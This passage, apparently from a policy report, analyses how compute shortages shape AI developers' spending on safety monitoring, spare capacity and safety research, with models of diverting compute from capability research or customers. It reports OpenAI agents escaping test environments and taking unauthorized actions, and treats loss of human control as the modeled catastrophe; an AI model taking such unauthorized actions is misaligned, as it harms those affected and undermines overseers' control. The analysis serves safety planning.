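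Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than delay for a fixed period. By that test, Anthropic could be right not to pause only if it had met the standard. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was genuine. He warned that its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned.

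The two companies may have acted more alike than they sounded. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic responded to its own incidents by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and pausing nonessential training. No other source here confirms this, but if the report is right, Anthropic also accepted delays and gave up product work.

### Why did OpenAI pay?

OpenAI was short of compute when it added these safeguards. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so that it could keep serving existing ones. Siddiqui attributes this to heavy use of Astra, not to monitoring, but the two competed for the same chips, and OpenAI kept the monitoring while it turned away new subscribers. If monitoring added 20% to the compute needed to serve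 Astra to customers, OpenAI could have run up to a fifth more of that work without it.

Scarcity therefore doesn't prevent a developer from devoting substantial compute to safeguards. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman as saying that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. In terms of the earlier 100-unit example, the break-in made managers value safeguards more, so the units used for safeguards rose above the cutoff and pushed other uses below it.

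Less encouragingly, most of the new spending came after a failure had already harmed another company. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest. It hasn't said whether the compute required was one reason it didn't monitor more. If staff had proposed wider monitoring and managers had refused because they lacked chips, that would be strong evidence that scarcity weakened protection.

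Anthropic's classifiers provide more direct evidence that compute overhead matters. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an overhead of about 23% had made the earlier system less practical to deploy. Overhead that high would discourage use even if chips were plentiful, and more so in a shortage. Anthropic's researchers responded by greatly reducing the compute the safeguard needs, so pressure to save compute may also have improved the safeguard.

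OpenAI had other reasons to act. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Freedman thought more researchers would have followed without a pause. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and faced government reviews of its models. These pressures might have led it to give up computing power for safeguards even if its managers' view of the danger hadn't changed.

A later decision depended less on an accident, since OpenAI acted on a warning before release. On September 28, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were concerned about the model's behavior. The new version was more persistent at finishing tasks, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once OpenAI weighed that persistence against unauthorized actions (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). However, the delay came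 during OpenAI's second pause and the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

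## How much spare capacity and backup do developers keep?

The leading developers don't publish how much spare capacity they keep, so outsiders have to infer it from how often services fail, how companies build data centers, and what contracts they sign with suppliers. Spare capacity does nothing useful until demand jumps or something breaks, so it is even harder to justify in advance than monitoring, which OpenAI expanded after a break-in had made the danger obvious.

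### Why customers wait when every chip is busy

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why a company can't use all its capacity and still respond quickly. In the simplest model, one server handles requests one at a time, and the requests arrive at random and vary in length. If the server is busy a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait before it starts on a request is ρ/(1−ρ) times the average handling time. The wait equals the handling time at 50% use and rises to 4 times the handling time at 80% and 19 times at 95%.

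The wait grows so fast because the server can clear a backlog only with the time left over from new requests, which at 95% use is 5% of its time. If a request takes 10 seconds, raising use from 80% to 95% lengthens the average wait from 40 seconds to more than three minutes, but lets the server handle only 19% more requests.

Large services do much better than this. If 100 servers share one queue, a similar model gives an average wait of about a tenth of the handling time at 95% use. A developer with thousands of servers could therefore run very close to full, as long as demand was steady and nothing broke.

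But demand isn't steady. Suppose customers need 60 units of compute on average and 90 on weekday mornings. A company that keeps 90 units for them leaves a third of that capacity unused on average, unless it finds other work for the chips at night. It could also ration customers' usage at busy hours, as Anthropic did in March 2026.

Research is the obvious work to fill the gap, because most experiments can wait until evening. A company that does this keeps a reserve without leaving many chips idle, but its researchers, including those who work on safety, lose compute whenever demand surges or equipment breaks down.

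### What an extra data center buys

Availability is the fraction of time that a service works. A service with 99% availability is down for 3.65 days a year. At 99.9% it is down for about 9 hours, and at 99.99% for 53 minutes.

Suppose a company needs four data centers to serve its customers, and each one works 99% of the time and fails independently of the others. With exactly four, the company has all the capacity it needs only 96% of the time. Adding a fifth raises this to 99.9% but requires buying 25% more compute. A smaller company that needs only one data center could reach 99.99% by adding a second, but that would double its compute.

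When chips are plentiful, keeping a fifth data center as a spare costs what the company pays for it. In a shortage, the company could use it to serve a quarter more customers, so leaving it idle means giving up the profit from those customers. This strongly tempts the company to run all five at full load, which leaves no spare.

The calculation also assumes that the data centers fail independently, which is optimistic. One faulty software update can take down all five.

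### How reliable are the main services?

Claude's API was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, with roughly 20 hours of disruption. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) calls this substandard for business software. The table compares that figure with later ones from the companies' own status pages. The June figures are from Anthropic (2026), and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected OpenAI's figures in early September.

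| Service | 90 days ending | Availability | Time lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Late April 2026 | 99.05% | 21 hours |
| Claude API | June 10 | 99.17% | 18 hours |
| Claude API | August 26 | 99.46% | 12 hours |
| Claude app and website | June 10 | 98.82% | 25 hours |
| Claude app and website | August 26 | 99.36% | 14 hours |
| ChatGPT | Early September | 99.64% | 8 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | Early September | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |

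None of these comes close to 99.99% availability, which would allow only 13 minutes of downtime in 90 days. But Anthropic reported 100% availability for its separate government service in the 90 days to August 26. That service may be easier to keep running because it has fewer users.

These percentages are rough. OpenAI (2026) warns that its figures are averages across all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so a particular customer's experience may have been much better or worse. The companies also maintain the pages themselves, and Notebookcheck found that during one outage, users' complaints rose before the official notices appeared.

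Long disruptions continued into the autumn. On November 25, ChatGPT had higher error rates than usual for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). Only some users had problems, but a complete outage of that length would use up all the downtime that a 99.99% uptime target allows in five years.

User complaints suggest that reliability got worse as the shortage began. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, counted the days on which complaints about a service exceeded ten times their usual level. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports a combined 6 such days for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

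The count probably exaggerates the change, because Claude was gaining users rapidly and more users send more complaints. Ookla calculated the usual level of complaints as the median for the whole period, including 2025, when Claude had fewer users. An outage of the same severity was therefore more likely to cross the threshold in 2026.

### Do outages mean too few chips?

Most outages with a stated cause weren't due to a lack of compute. Anthropic listed nine incidents between November 3 and November 17, 2026, and described only one, which lasted four minutes, as an overload. Others affected sign-ins, purchases and a connection to Microsoft 365 that failed because of a problem at Microsoft. Several have no stated cause, so some could also have involved a lack of capacity.

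Spare chips wouldn't have fixed a broken sign-in page. They might have shortened other incidents by giving engineers somewhere to move the work, but nobody outside the company can tell which ones.

Claude's availability improved between June and August, after Anthropic started renting SpaceX's data center in May. The improvement would fit with a lack of compute having caused failures, but better software could explain it equally well. The two 90-day periods being compared also overlap by about two weeks.

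Failures can also spread from one company to another. In October 2025, an error at an outside provider exposed a weakness in Anthropic's systems and disrupted Claude for about two and a half hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok had outages within a few hours. Many news reports blamed Microsoft's cloud, which all three use, but Notebookcheck found no record of a failure there that day. Customers who pay for two AI services as a precaution usually can't find out whether both depend on the same data center.

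### Saving progress during training

Training runs also break down, far more often than customer services do, because thousands of chips work on one calculation and a single failure can stop them all. Developers therefore save the model's state at regular intervals. After a failure, they fix or replace the faulty part and continue from the last save.

Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work repeated after each failure. Let δ be the time a save takes, *M* the average time between failures, and *T* the interval between saves. Saving uses a fraction δ/*T* of the run. A failure happens on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys *T*/2 of work. Failures therefore waste another *T*/(2*M*) of the run. The total fraction lost is smallest when *T* = √(2δ*M*), where it is about √(2δ/*M*).

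Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3 describes a run on about 16,000 chips that stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, an average of once every 185 minutes. If each save stops training for one minute (an assumption, not Meta's figure), saving about every 19 minutes would lose the least training time.

| Interval between saves | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
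| 5 minutes | 20% | 1.4% | 21% |
| 19 minutes | 5.3% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 60 minutes | 1.7% | 16% | 18% |

Restarting takes time as well. If it took 10 minutes after every failure, the run would lose another 5%.

Larger training runs fail more often. If chips were as reliable as Meta's in 2024, a run on 100,000 of them would stop about every 30 minutes. If each save paused the run for one minute, the run would lose roughly a quarter of its time. Cutting that pause to five seconds would reduce the loss to about 7%, the equivalent of adding almost 20,000 chips. Newer chips and software may fail less often, so these figures illustrate how the problem grows with size and aren't estimates of what today's largest runs lose.

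A shortage of compute gives developers more reason to invest in this kind of resilience, because faster saves and repairs let them get more useful work from the same chips. Spare data centers instead take chips away from other work.

### A data center without backup generators

A typical data center has batteries that take over when the power fails, generators that start a little later, and two separate power connections for each server. Microsoft left all of these out for the AI chips at its Fairwater site near Atlanta to cut costs and open the site sooner. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company chose a place with a very reliable grid, where it can achieve 99.99% availability for what 99.9% normally costs.

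A rough calculation suggests this was sensible. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates that the site cost $24.1 billion and has 636 megawatts of power for its computers. Spread over five years, the capital cost is about $550,000 an hour, so 53 minutes without power each year would waste about $0.5 million.

Suppose backup equipment costs $500,000 a megawatt and lasts 20 years. It would then cost about $16 million a year, and would pay for itself only if the site lost power for at least 29 hours a year. These prices are invented, and the calculation ignores the time needed to restart work after a power cut. But the gap is wide enough that only a very long restart would change the answer.

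Opening early is worth even more. If the finished site had to wait a month for generators, about $400 million of its capital cost would be wasted. The loss would be greater in a shortage, because chips then earn more than they cost. Scarcity therefore plausibly led Microsoft to give up redundancy at Fairwater, although it might have made the same choice to save money if chips had been plentiful.

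The harm from a power cut also depends on what the company runs at the site. Epoch AI thinks the site probably provides OpenAI with compute for training. If the power fails during training, the company loses some progress and has to restart, but nobody outside it needs to notice. If the site were handling customers' requests instead, thousands of people would see errors at once, and agents might stop halfway through a task. A company that moved customers onto such a site during a shortage would give them less protection than the site's designers would have chosen for them.

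Microsoft has connected its Fairwater data center in Atlanta to a similar site in Wisconsin. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager explains that this network runs one complex job across many sites, whereas a traditional data center runs millions of separate applications. If that job needs both sites, a failure at either one can interrupt it, so connecting them doesn't necessarily provide a backup.

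Fairwater Atlanta also concentrates an estimated 769,000 H100-equivalents in one place, equal to 44% of OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025.

### Several suppliers, but no spare

A developer can also protect itself by using more than one supplier. Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to decide which work goes to which chips, partly so that it would depend less on any one supplier.

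Using several suppliers helps if one kind of chip has a design flaw or one cloud company raises its prices. It helps less when compute is scarce, because if one supplier disappears, the others may be full. If four suppliers each provide a quarter of a company's compute and all of it is in use, losing one still removes a quarter of the company's capacity.

The suppliers also share suppliers of their own. An earthquake or a war in Taiwan could interrupt TSMC's deliveries of all four types of chip at once. Chips already in data centers would keep working, but developers would struggle to replace or add to them.

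Anthropic's mix of chips may also become less varied. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, estimates that chips supplied by Broadcom will make up more than 70% of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade. Relying mainly on one type may lower costs and reduce the work of adapting software, but a flaw in that type would affect most of the company's compute.

### Renting from a rival

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic and sell AI products that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own compute needs first, and that they may learn about its plans from what it rents. They also own stakes in Anthropic and buy its models, which gives them reasons to keep it running.

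Its contracts with SpaceX, which owns the company that makes Grok, are easier to end. The original deal runs through May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing for a share sale (quoted in Willison, 2026). Later deals raised the possible total to $120.5 billion.

Once SpaceX delivers all the contracted compute, Anthropic would pay it about $3.1 billion a month, according to the financial newsletter *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That is more than $9 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute from July through September 2026. Either company can give notice of termination after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so SpaceX could withdraw all of this compute by the end of May 2027.

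Ninety days is very little time to replace so much capacity in a shortage. Anthropic would have to outbid other users, limit its customers again or take chips from research. In the earlier 100-unit example, suddenly losing 20 units would raise the cutoff sharply, and the projects at risk would include safety projects just above the old cutoff. A reserve for customers would also protect safety research, because managers would have less need to take chips from that research.

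SpaceX has a strong reason not to leave, though. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Few companies would give up a third of their revenue to hinder a competitor. SpaceX might still do it if it needed the chips for its own models or found a customer who would pay more, and both become more likely as the shortage worsens.

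The 90-day term also lets Anthropic leave if demand falls or cheaper capacity becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up SpaceX's data centers first.

### The price of short notice

Flexible capacity is expensive. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned share sale, reports that the company used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half its compute bill. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts.

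Anthropic didn't disclose the difference in price between the short-term compute and the same capacity under a long contract. It attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to the short-term compute and to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. If the short-term compute cost 13% more, the extra cost would have been as large as the loss.

Anthropic put the compute to work immediately, so this was what it paid for having reserved too little in earlier years. Keeping a large reserve would also have been expensive, and in 2024 nobody could be sure that demand would grow so much. But the price of short-term compute shows that running without a reserve costs money too, even when a company finds a supplier in time.

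Long contracts carry the opposite risk. Anthropic's obligations, nearly all for compute, had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that when the known total was still $518 billion, Reuters found that Anthropic couldn't cancel most of it. Financing is one reason the terms are so rigid. Epoch AI explains that outside investors pay for much of the equipment upfront, and a long lease makes their repayment more predictable.

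Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts its contracted future revenue at about $10.8 billion as of June. If usage dropped, Anthropic would have a huge amount of unplanned spare compute. Safety experiments could use those chips while displacing almost no other work, provided the company could still pay its researchers.

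Even a long contract doesn't guarantee that the chips will arrive. About $213.8 billion of the commitments Anthropic reported on November 2 can still be ended or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding money or a building. For example, $34.9 billion of its agreement with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda can't lease its site. Nearly all payments under these uncertain agreements fall after September 2027, so the risk is mostly to future growth, not to the capacity Anthropic uses now.

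Anthropic is trying to get some flexibility more cheaply through a program called Anthropic Direct. It secures space in dedicated data centers early but waits to order chips until it knows better how many it needs. Space and power cost much less to hold in reserve than chips, because an unused building doesn't become outdated as quickly. Anthropic hopes to replace its expensive short-term compute with this capacity, but the plan works only if it can buy chips when it wants them.

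## If safety gets more computing power, who should give it up?

A developer with little spare compute can find a lot more for safety only by taking it from capability research or from customers. Cutting research delays stronger models, while cutting what customers get means tighter usage limits and less revenue. The better choice depends on how much progress relies on compute and on how much danger the extra safety work would remove.

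### What a cut costs in progress

Research needs people or AI agents to think of ideas, and compute to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: the speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods, which get more capability out of the same chips.

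Dean and Larsen's invented company uses 64% of its compute for capability research. If it moved 5 points of that to safety and kept the same researchers, its capability research would slow to (59/64)^0.45, or 96.4%, of its previous speed, so a year's work would take about two weeks longer. The company uses only 4% of its compute for research that has little effect on capability, so those 5 points could more than double its safety research.

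A deep cut is another matter. At 20% of compute, capability research is 41% slower, and a year's work takes 20 months.

The exponent of 0.45 is an assumption, and the cost of a deep cut depends heavily on it.

| Exponent on research compute | Slowdown if capability research falls from 64% to 59% of compute | To 20% | To 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 11% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 29% | 35% |
| 0.45 | 4% | 41% | 48% |
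| 0.6 | 5% | 50% | 58% |
| 1 | 8% | 69% | 77% |

Gan uses an exponent of 0.5 to relate compute to research speed, and Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times as much compute makes research 1.9 times as fast implies 0.51. This agreement is limited evidence for the figure, because both numbers are modeling assumptions rather than separate measurements. Epoch AI warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change those estimates by almost a factor of ten.

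The last row describes a company where AI agents do all the research and run on the same chips as the experiments. A cut in compute reduces labor and experiments together, so research slows in proportion. Real companies are somewhere in between, so 41% is probably too low for a company whose AI already does much of its research. The figure also leaves out the effect of smaller training runs. But at any exponent in the table, moving 5 points slows research only slightly.

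### How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from compute?

Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

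Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that test scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5–2.8). Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

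Tadepalli objects that training compute isn't the same as research compute. The final training run is only the last step in developing a model, as Denain and Wu explain for Epoch AI. Before it, companies use compute for experiments, generating data, and training models they never release. Anthropic could have greatly expanded this earlier work without training compute growing any faster.

The company would also have had good reason to increase its research compute. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, so a company that can buy compute at a steady price should double its research compute too. Progress then doubles, and on a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from labor and 45% from compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

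Both figures could be right, because they measure different effects. Without AI, Anthropic might never have wanted the extra research compute, so AI could be responsible for 80% of the acceleration. But if research compute had stayed fixed while AI improved, much of the acceleration wouldn't have happened. The second effect is the one that matters for a limit on research compute, and Tadepalli concludes that his result favors such limits.

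The assumption that compute has a steady price is doubtful in a shortage. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI would get 80% of the credit only if each doubling of research compute made the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If its research compute also quadrupled, the last unit would, at that rate, have cost over six times as much as the first. That increase seems too steep, since chip rents rose by only about 30% in early 2026, although the opportunity cost of compute inside the company may have risen faster.

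Another possible explanation relies less on either AI labor or extra experiments. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents weren't yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's models didn't begin to improve faster until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same technique later.

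METR agrees that other factors probably played a part in late 2025. It thinks AI explains why the fast pace has continued, but its reasons aren't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Greenblatt himself had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on any simple formula.

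If METR is right, though, experiments may now be the tighter limit. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling overall progress would require software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because training compute also contributes to progress. If experiments matter about as much as labor, Cotra finds, labor must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Researchers working that much faster produce far more ideas, so each chip taken from them leaves more ideas untested. The true exponent at Anthropic could therefore be higher than 0.45.

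### A model with customers in it

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* counts what customers lose when safety gets more compute, so it can compare taking that compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Like Gan's racing model, it covers 18 months at full speed, but it includes only one company. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

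The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the chance per month that this happens if it hasn't happened already:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the hazard from using a model of a given capability for a month, and *k* is the hazard from each step up in capability, however fast the company takes it. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both, and adding 0.69 to *S* halves all later hazard. If the total hazard over the whole period is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

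At the start, half of the company's rate of safety learning comes from watching its models in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety, so tripling that share from 5% to 15% speeds up safety learning by only about 37%.

A regulator chooses the split that makes *H* as small as possible while limiting how much customers lose. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Their benefit also grows with the square root of their compute, so their share can fall from 45% to about 35% (√(35.2/45) ≈ 0.885), and all 10 percentage points can go to safety.

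| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, most of it early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Customers pay, twelve stages | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51.0% |

If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage policy lowers it to 14%. Both results come from cutting *H* by about half. The starting risks and much of the benefit are assumptions. Gan again takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk to 40%, which is also that group's judgment. The model therefore shows what follows if those judgments are right, not how dangerous AI is.

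It also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts, perhaps because an AI that is still under control helps align its successors. In a version where the danger continues, a constant policy with the same limit on lost services leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%.

### When customers should pay and when research should

Moving a unit of compute to safety removes about 25% more hazard when it comes from capability research than when it comes from customers, because slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives.

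But slower research can also leave customers worse off, because they get better models later and may wait longer for extra compute. In Gan's model, capability research stops at the end of the period and frees its chips. If customers can use them all, their share jumps to 95%, and delaying research postpones that jump. In that case, taking compute from customers removes 0.084 units of hazard for each unit of service lost, while taking it from research removes 0.062, so customers should give up the compute.

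If customers can't use the freed chips, a delay deprives them only of the better models. In that case, taking compute from research removes 0.111 units of hazard for each unit of lost service, and research should give up compute too. The break-even customer share after capability research ends is 63.5%.

A company seems unlikely to stop improving its models once they surpass top experts. If research continued and kept its chips, customers would have no later jump in computing power to wait for, which strengthens the case for taking compute from research now.

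Whether research or customers should give up compute also depends on the current split. Gan finds that if capability research uses more than 64% of compute, research is the better source even when customers could use every freed chip. Taking 5 percentage points from a large research program is a small proportional cut, so it causes little delay. If research uses less than 42%, customers are the better source whether or not they could use every freed chip.

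Anthropic's securities filing suggests that its capability research may exceed the upper limit of 64% of compute spending. Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of that spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. But the 73% includes free users, safety work and staff use of Claude, so capability research alone could still be under 64%. If it is over the limit, extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research.

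A shortage probably also favors taking compute from research, because the less compute customers have, the more they lose with each further cut. In the model, once customers' share falls to about 22%, taking compute from research does less harm than taking it from them, whatever happens to research's chips later. Anthropic's subscribers had already accepted tighter limits in March, and the company describes itself in a filing as "first and foremost a research lab".

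All of this depends on how quickly the value of extra service declines. If it declines much faster than in Gan's main case, research should always give up some of the computing power that safety gains. If it declines more slowly, all of that power should come from customer service. Nobody has measured this rate of decline well, and Gan presents it as a choice about how to value customers' use of AI.

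### Why spend early?

In the table, putting most of the safety compute at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by another 5 to 7 points, and customers lose no more service overall. Knowledge reduces the hazard only in the months after it is gained, so knowledge gained near the end helps very little. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted early, because the company has fewer chips then and its models are less useful.

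The simplest policy of this kind gets most of the benefit. It gives safety about a quarter of all compute until the company is 30% of the way to the final capability, then cuts safety's share back to 5%.

Using compute for safety early could be a mistake if researchers learn much more from stronger AI models. In Gan's model, the advice to use it early could reverse only if safety work became at least three times as productive over the period. That is possible, because some dangerous behavior may not appear in weaker AI models at all.

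A company would also struggle to hire people fast enough to use a quarter of its compute well. Gan's model leaves out this hiring delay. It also assumes that how much a safety team learns depends on its share of the company's compute, not the amount. If the amount mattered, the team would learn more from the same share later, when the company has more compute, and the case for devoting compute to safety early would be weaker.

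### When safety work also makes models more capable

Some safety research also speeds up capability research. Moving compute to this work slows progress less than the amount of compute moved suggests. Customers get better models sooner, but researchers have less time to learn about safety.

This makes it riskier to fix safety's share before knowing how safety research works. If safety research has no effect on capability, committing early raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 points in Gan's main case. If it might affect capability, committing early can raise that chance by 5.9 points. Customers lose less than expected, so the regulator could have chosen more safety work but didn't know that when it committed.

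Learning which safety projects advance capability would therefore help more than learning exactly how productive safety research is. Dean and Larsen avoid part of the problem by counting any project that advances capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. But such projects must then compete for compute inside the limit.

### A cap on capability research

Dean and Larsen's plan takes compute only from capability research and gives most of it to customers. In their example, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Customers receive about 70% of the freed compute, which raises their share from 19% to 51%. Safeguard classifiers and research with little effect on capability each rise from 4% to 11%.

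The plan is mainly a way of pacing, which means deliberately delaying the arrival of AI with a given capability. It could suit a company that is turning customers away, because chips it moves from research to serving customers start earning money at once. But the company could use that money to buy more chips, and its capability research could then grow, because the cap limits only the share of compute used for that research, not the amount.

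Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in which AI builds better AI. As a check on this estimate, the table shows the earlier formula's results for a company that starts at 64%. The last two rows show the results if its compute doubles every six months.

| Assumption | Delay if the explosion was one year away | If it was two years away |
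|---|---|---|
| Labor and total compute stay fixed | 11 months | 22 months |
| Labor stays fixed, compute grows | 7 months | 10 months |
| AI agents on the capped chips do all the research, compute grows | 11 months | 12 months |

Compute is growing so fast that a company capped at 15% has as much for capability research as it would have had about a year earlier without the cap. The delay can't be much longer than that, so one year is a reasonable estimate, though slightly optimistic for a company that still relies on its human researchers.

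Dean and Larsen think a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

### Would a capped developer lose its lead?

A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a comparable Chinese one. If it capped capability research at 20% of its compute while the Chinese company used 64%, it would still have about 9% more compute for that research. With a 15% cap, it would have 18% less than the Chinese company, and by Greenblatt's formula its research would be about 9% slower. At that rate, a lead of several months would take years to disappear.

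Theft could end the lead much sooner. Parrack argues that a technical lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model or copy its abilities from its answers, and that slowing down would give American developers time to improve their security.

Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow OpenAI down at all, because rushing has caused its own delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to pauses, an abandoned training run and a canceled release, and it has notified more than 100 organizations about unwanted activity by its agents. But a cap on compute wouldn't have secured the test environments those agents escaped from. OpenAI would also have had to assign engineers to that work.

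A capped developer could also fall behind another American company. If Anthropic accepted a 15% cap and OpenAI didn't, Anthropic's research could slow by almost half while its closest rival continued at the same pace. Few companies would accept that alone, given the rewards for winning, so a cap needs to apply to all the leading developers.

### Hidden and relabeled research

Developers under a cap would have strong reasons to evade it. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic reporting system couldn't reliably verify a slowdown. They worry most about companies doing research on unreported chips and labeling capability research as something else, which can happen without anyone intending to lie. They believe stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%.

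If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap might actually be using 21% for capability research. Its research would then be 39% slower than before the cap instead of 48% slower, so the cap would keep most of its effect. Without audits, capability research could exceed the cap by far more.

A shortage can also undermine a cap, because a developer that accepts one can rent its spare chips to a developer that doesn't. This danger is realistic, since SpaceX already rents data centers to Anthropic. Such a deal would move capability research to a different company, perhaps one with weaker safeguards, and the industry might not slow down at all.

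### What if safety teams can't use the chips?

In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute for research with little effect on capability almost triples. If the company's total compute also quadruples within a year, those researchers would have about 11 times as much compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when it disbanded, and a team of that size would have trouble using that much more compute well.

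This is a good argument against taking compute from customers to give to safety teams, but a much weaker one against slowing capability research, because a slower pace gives people more time to study the models they already have. Gan's results support this. When nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, taking compute from capability research always sacrifices less than taking it from customers.

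A developer in that position could give its safety teams as much computing power as they can use well and give customers the rest, which is roughly Dean and Larsen's plan.

### More months at risk

Slowing down also means spending longer with dangerous models before safer ones replace them. In Gan's main case, the benefit of more time to learn is more than five times the harm from longer exposure. But if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing down on its own makes catastrophe more likely. Safety work could still lower the risk overall, but it would then lower it more if its compute came from customers.

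The timing of cuts can reduce the exposure. When Gan's regulator allows customers to lose more service, the best policies make the deepest cuts to capability research early, while models are still relatively safe, and restore it later. This delays every dangerous level of capability and gives researchers longer to prepare, while adding few months at those levels.

Gan's model may understate the danger of Dean and Larsen's plan, because the monthly danger in the model depends on how capable the AI is, not on how many copies are running. The plan would raise customers' share of compute from 19% to 51%, so people would be running almost three times as many AI agents at once, each of which could misbehave. The plan would also increase safeguard classifiers by about the same factor, but these detect misuse by customers. Detecting agents that act against their instructions takes a different kind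 of monitoring, which would have to use some of the compute taken from research.

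## How can these choices be forecast?

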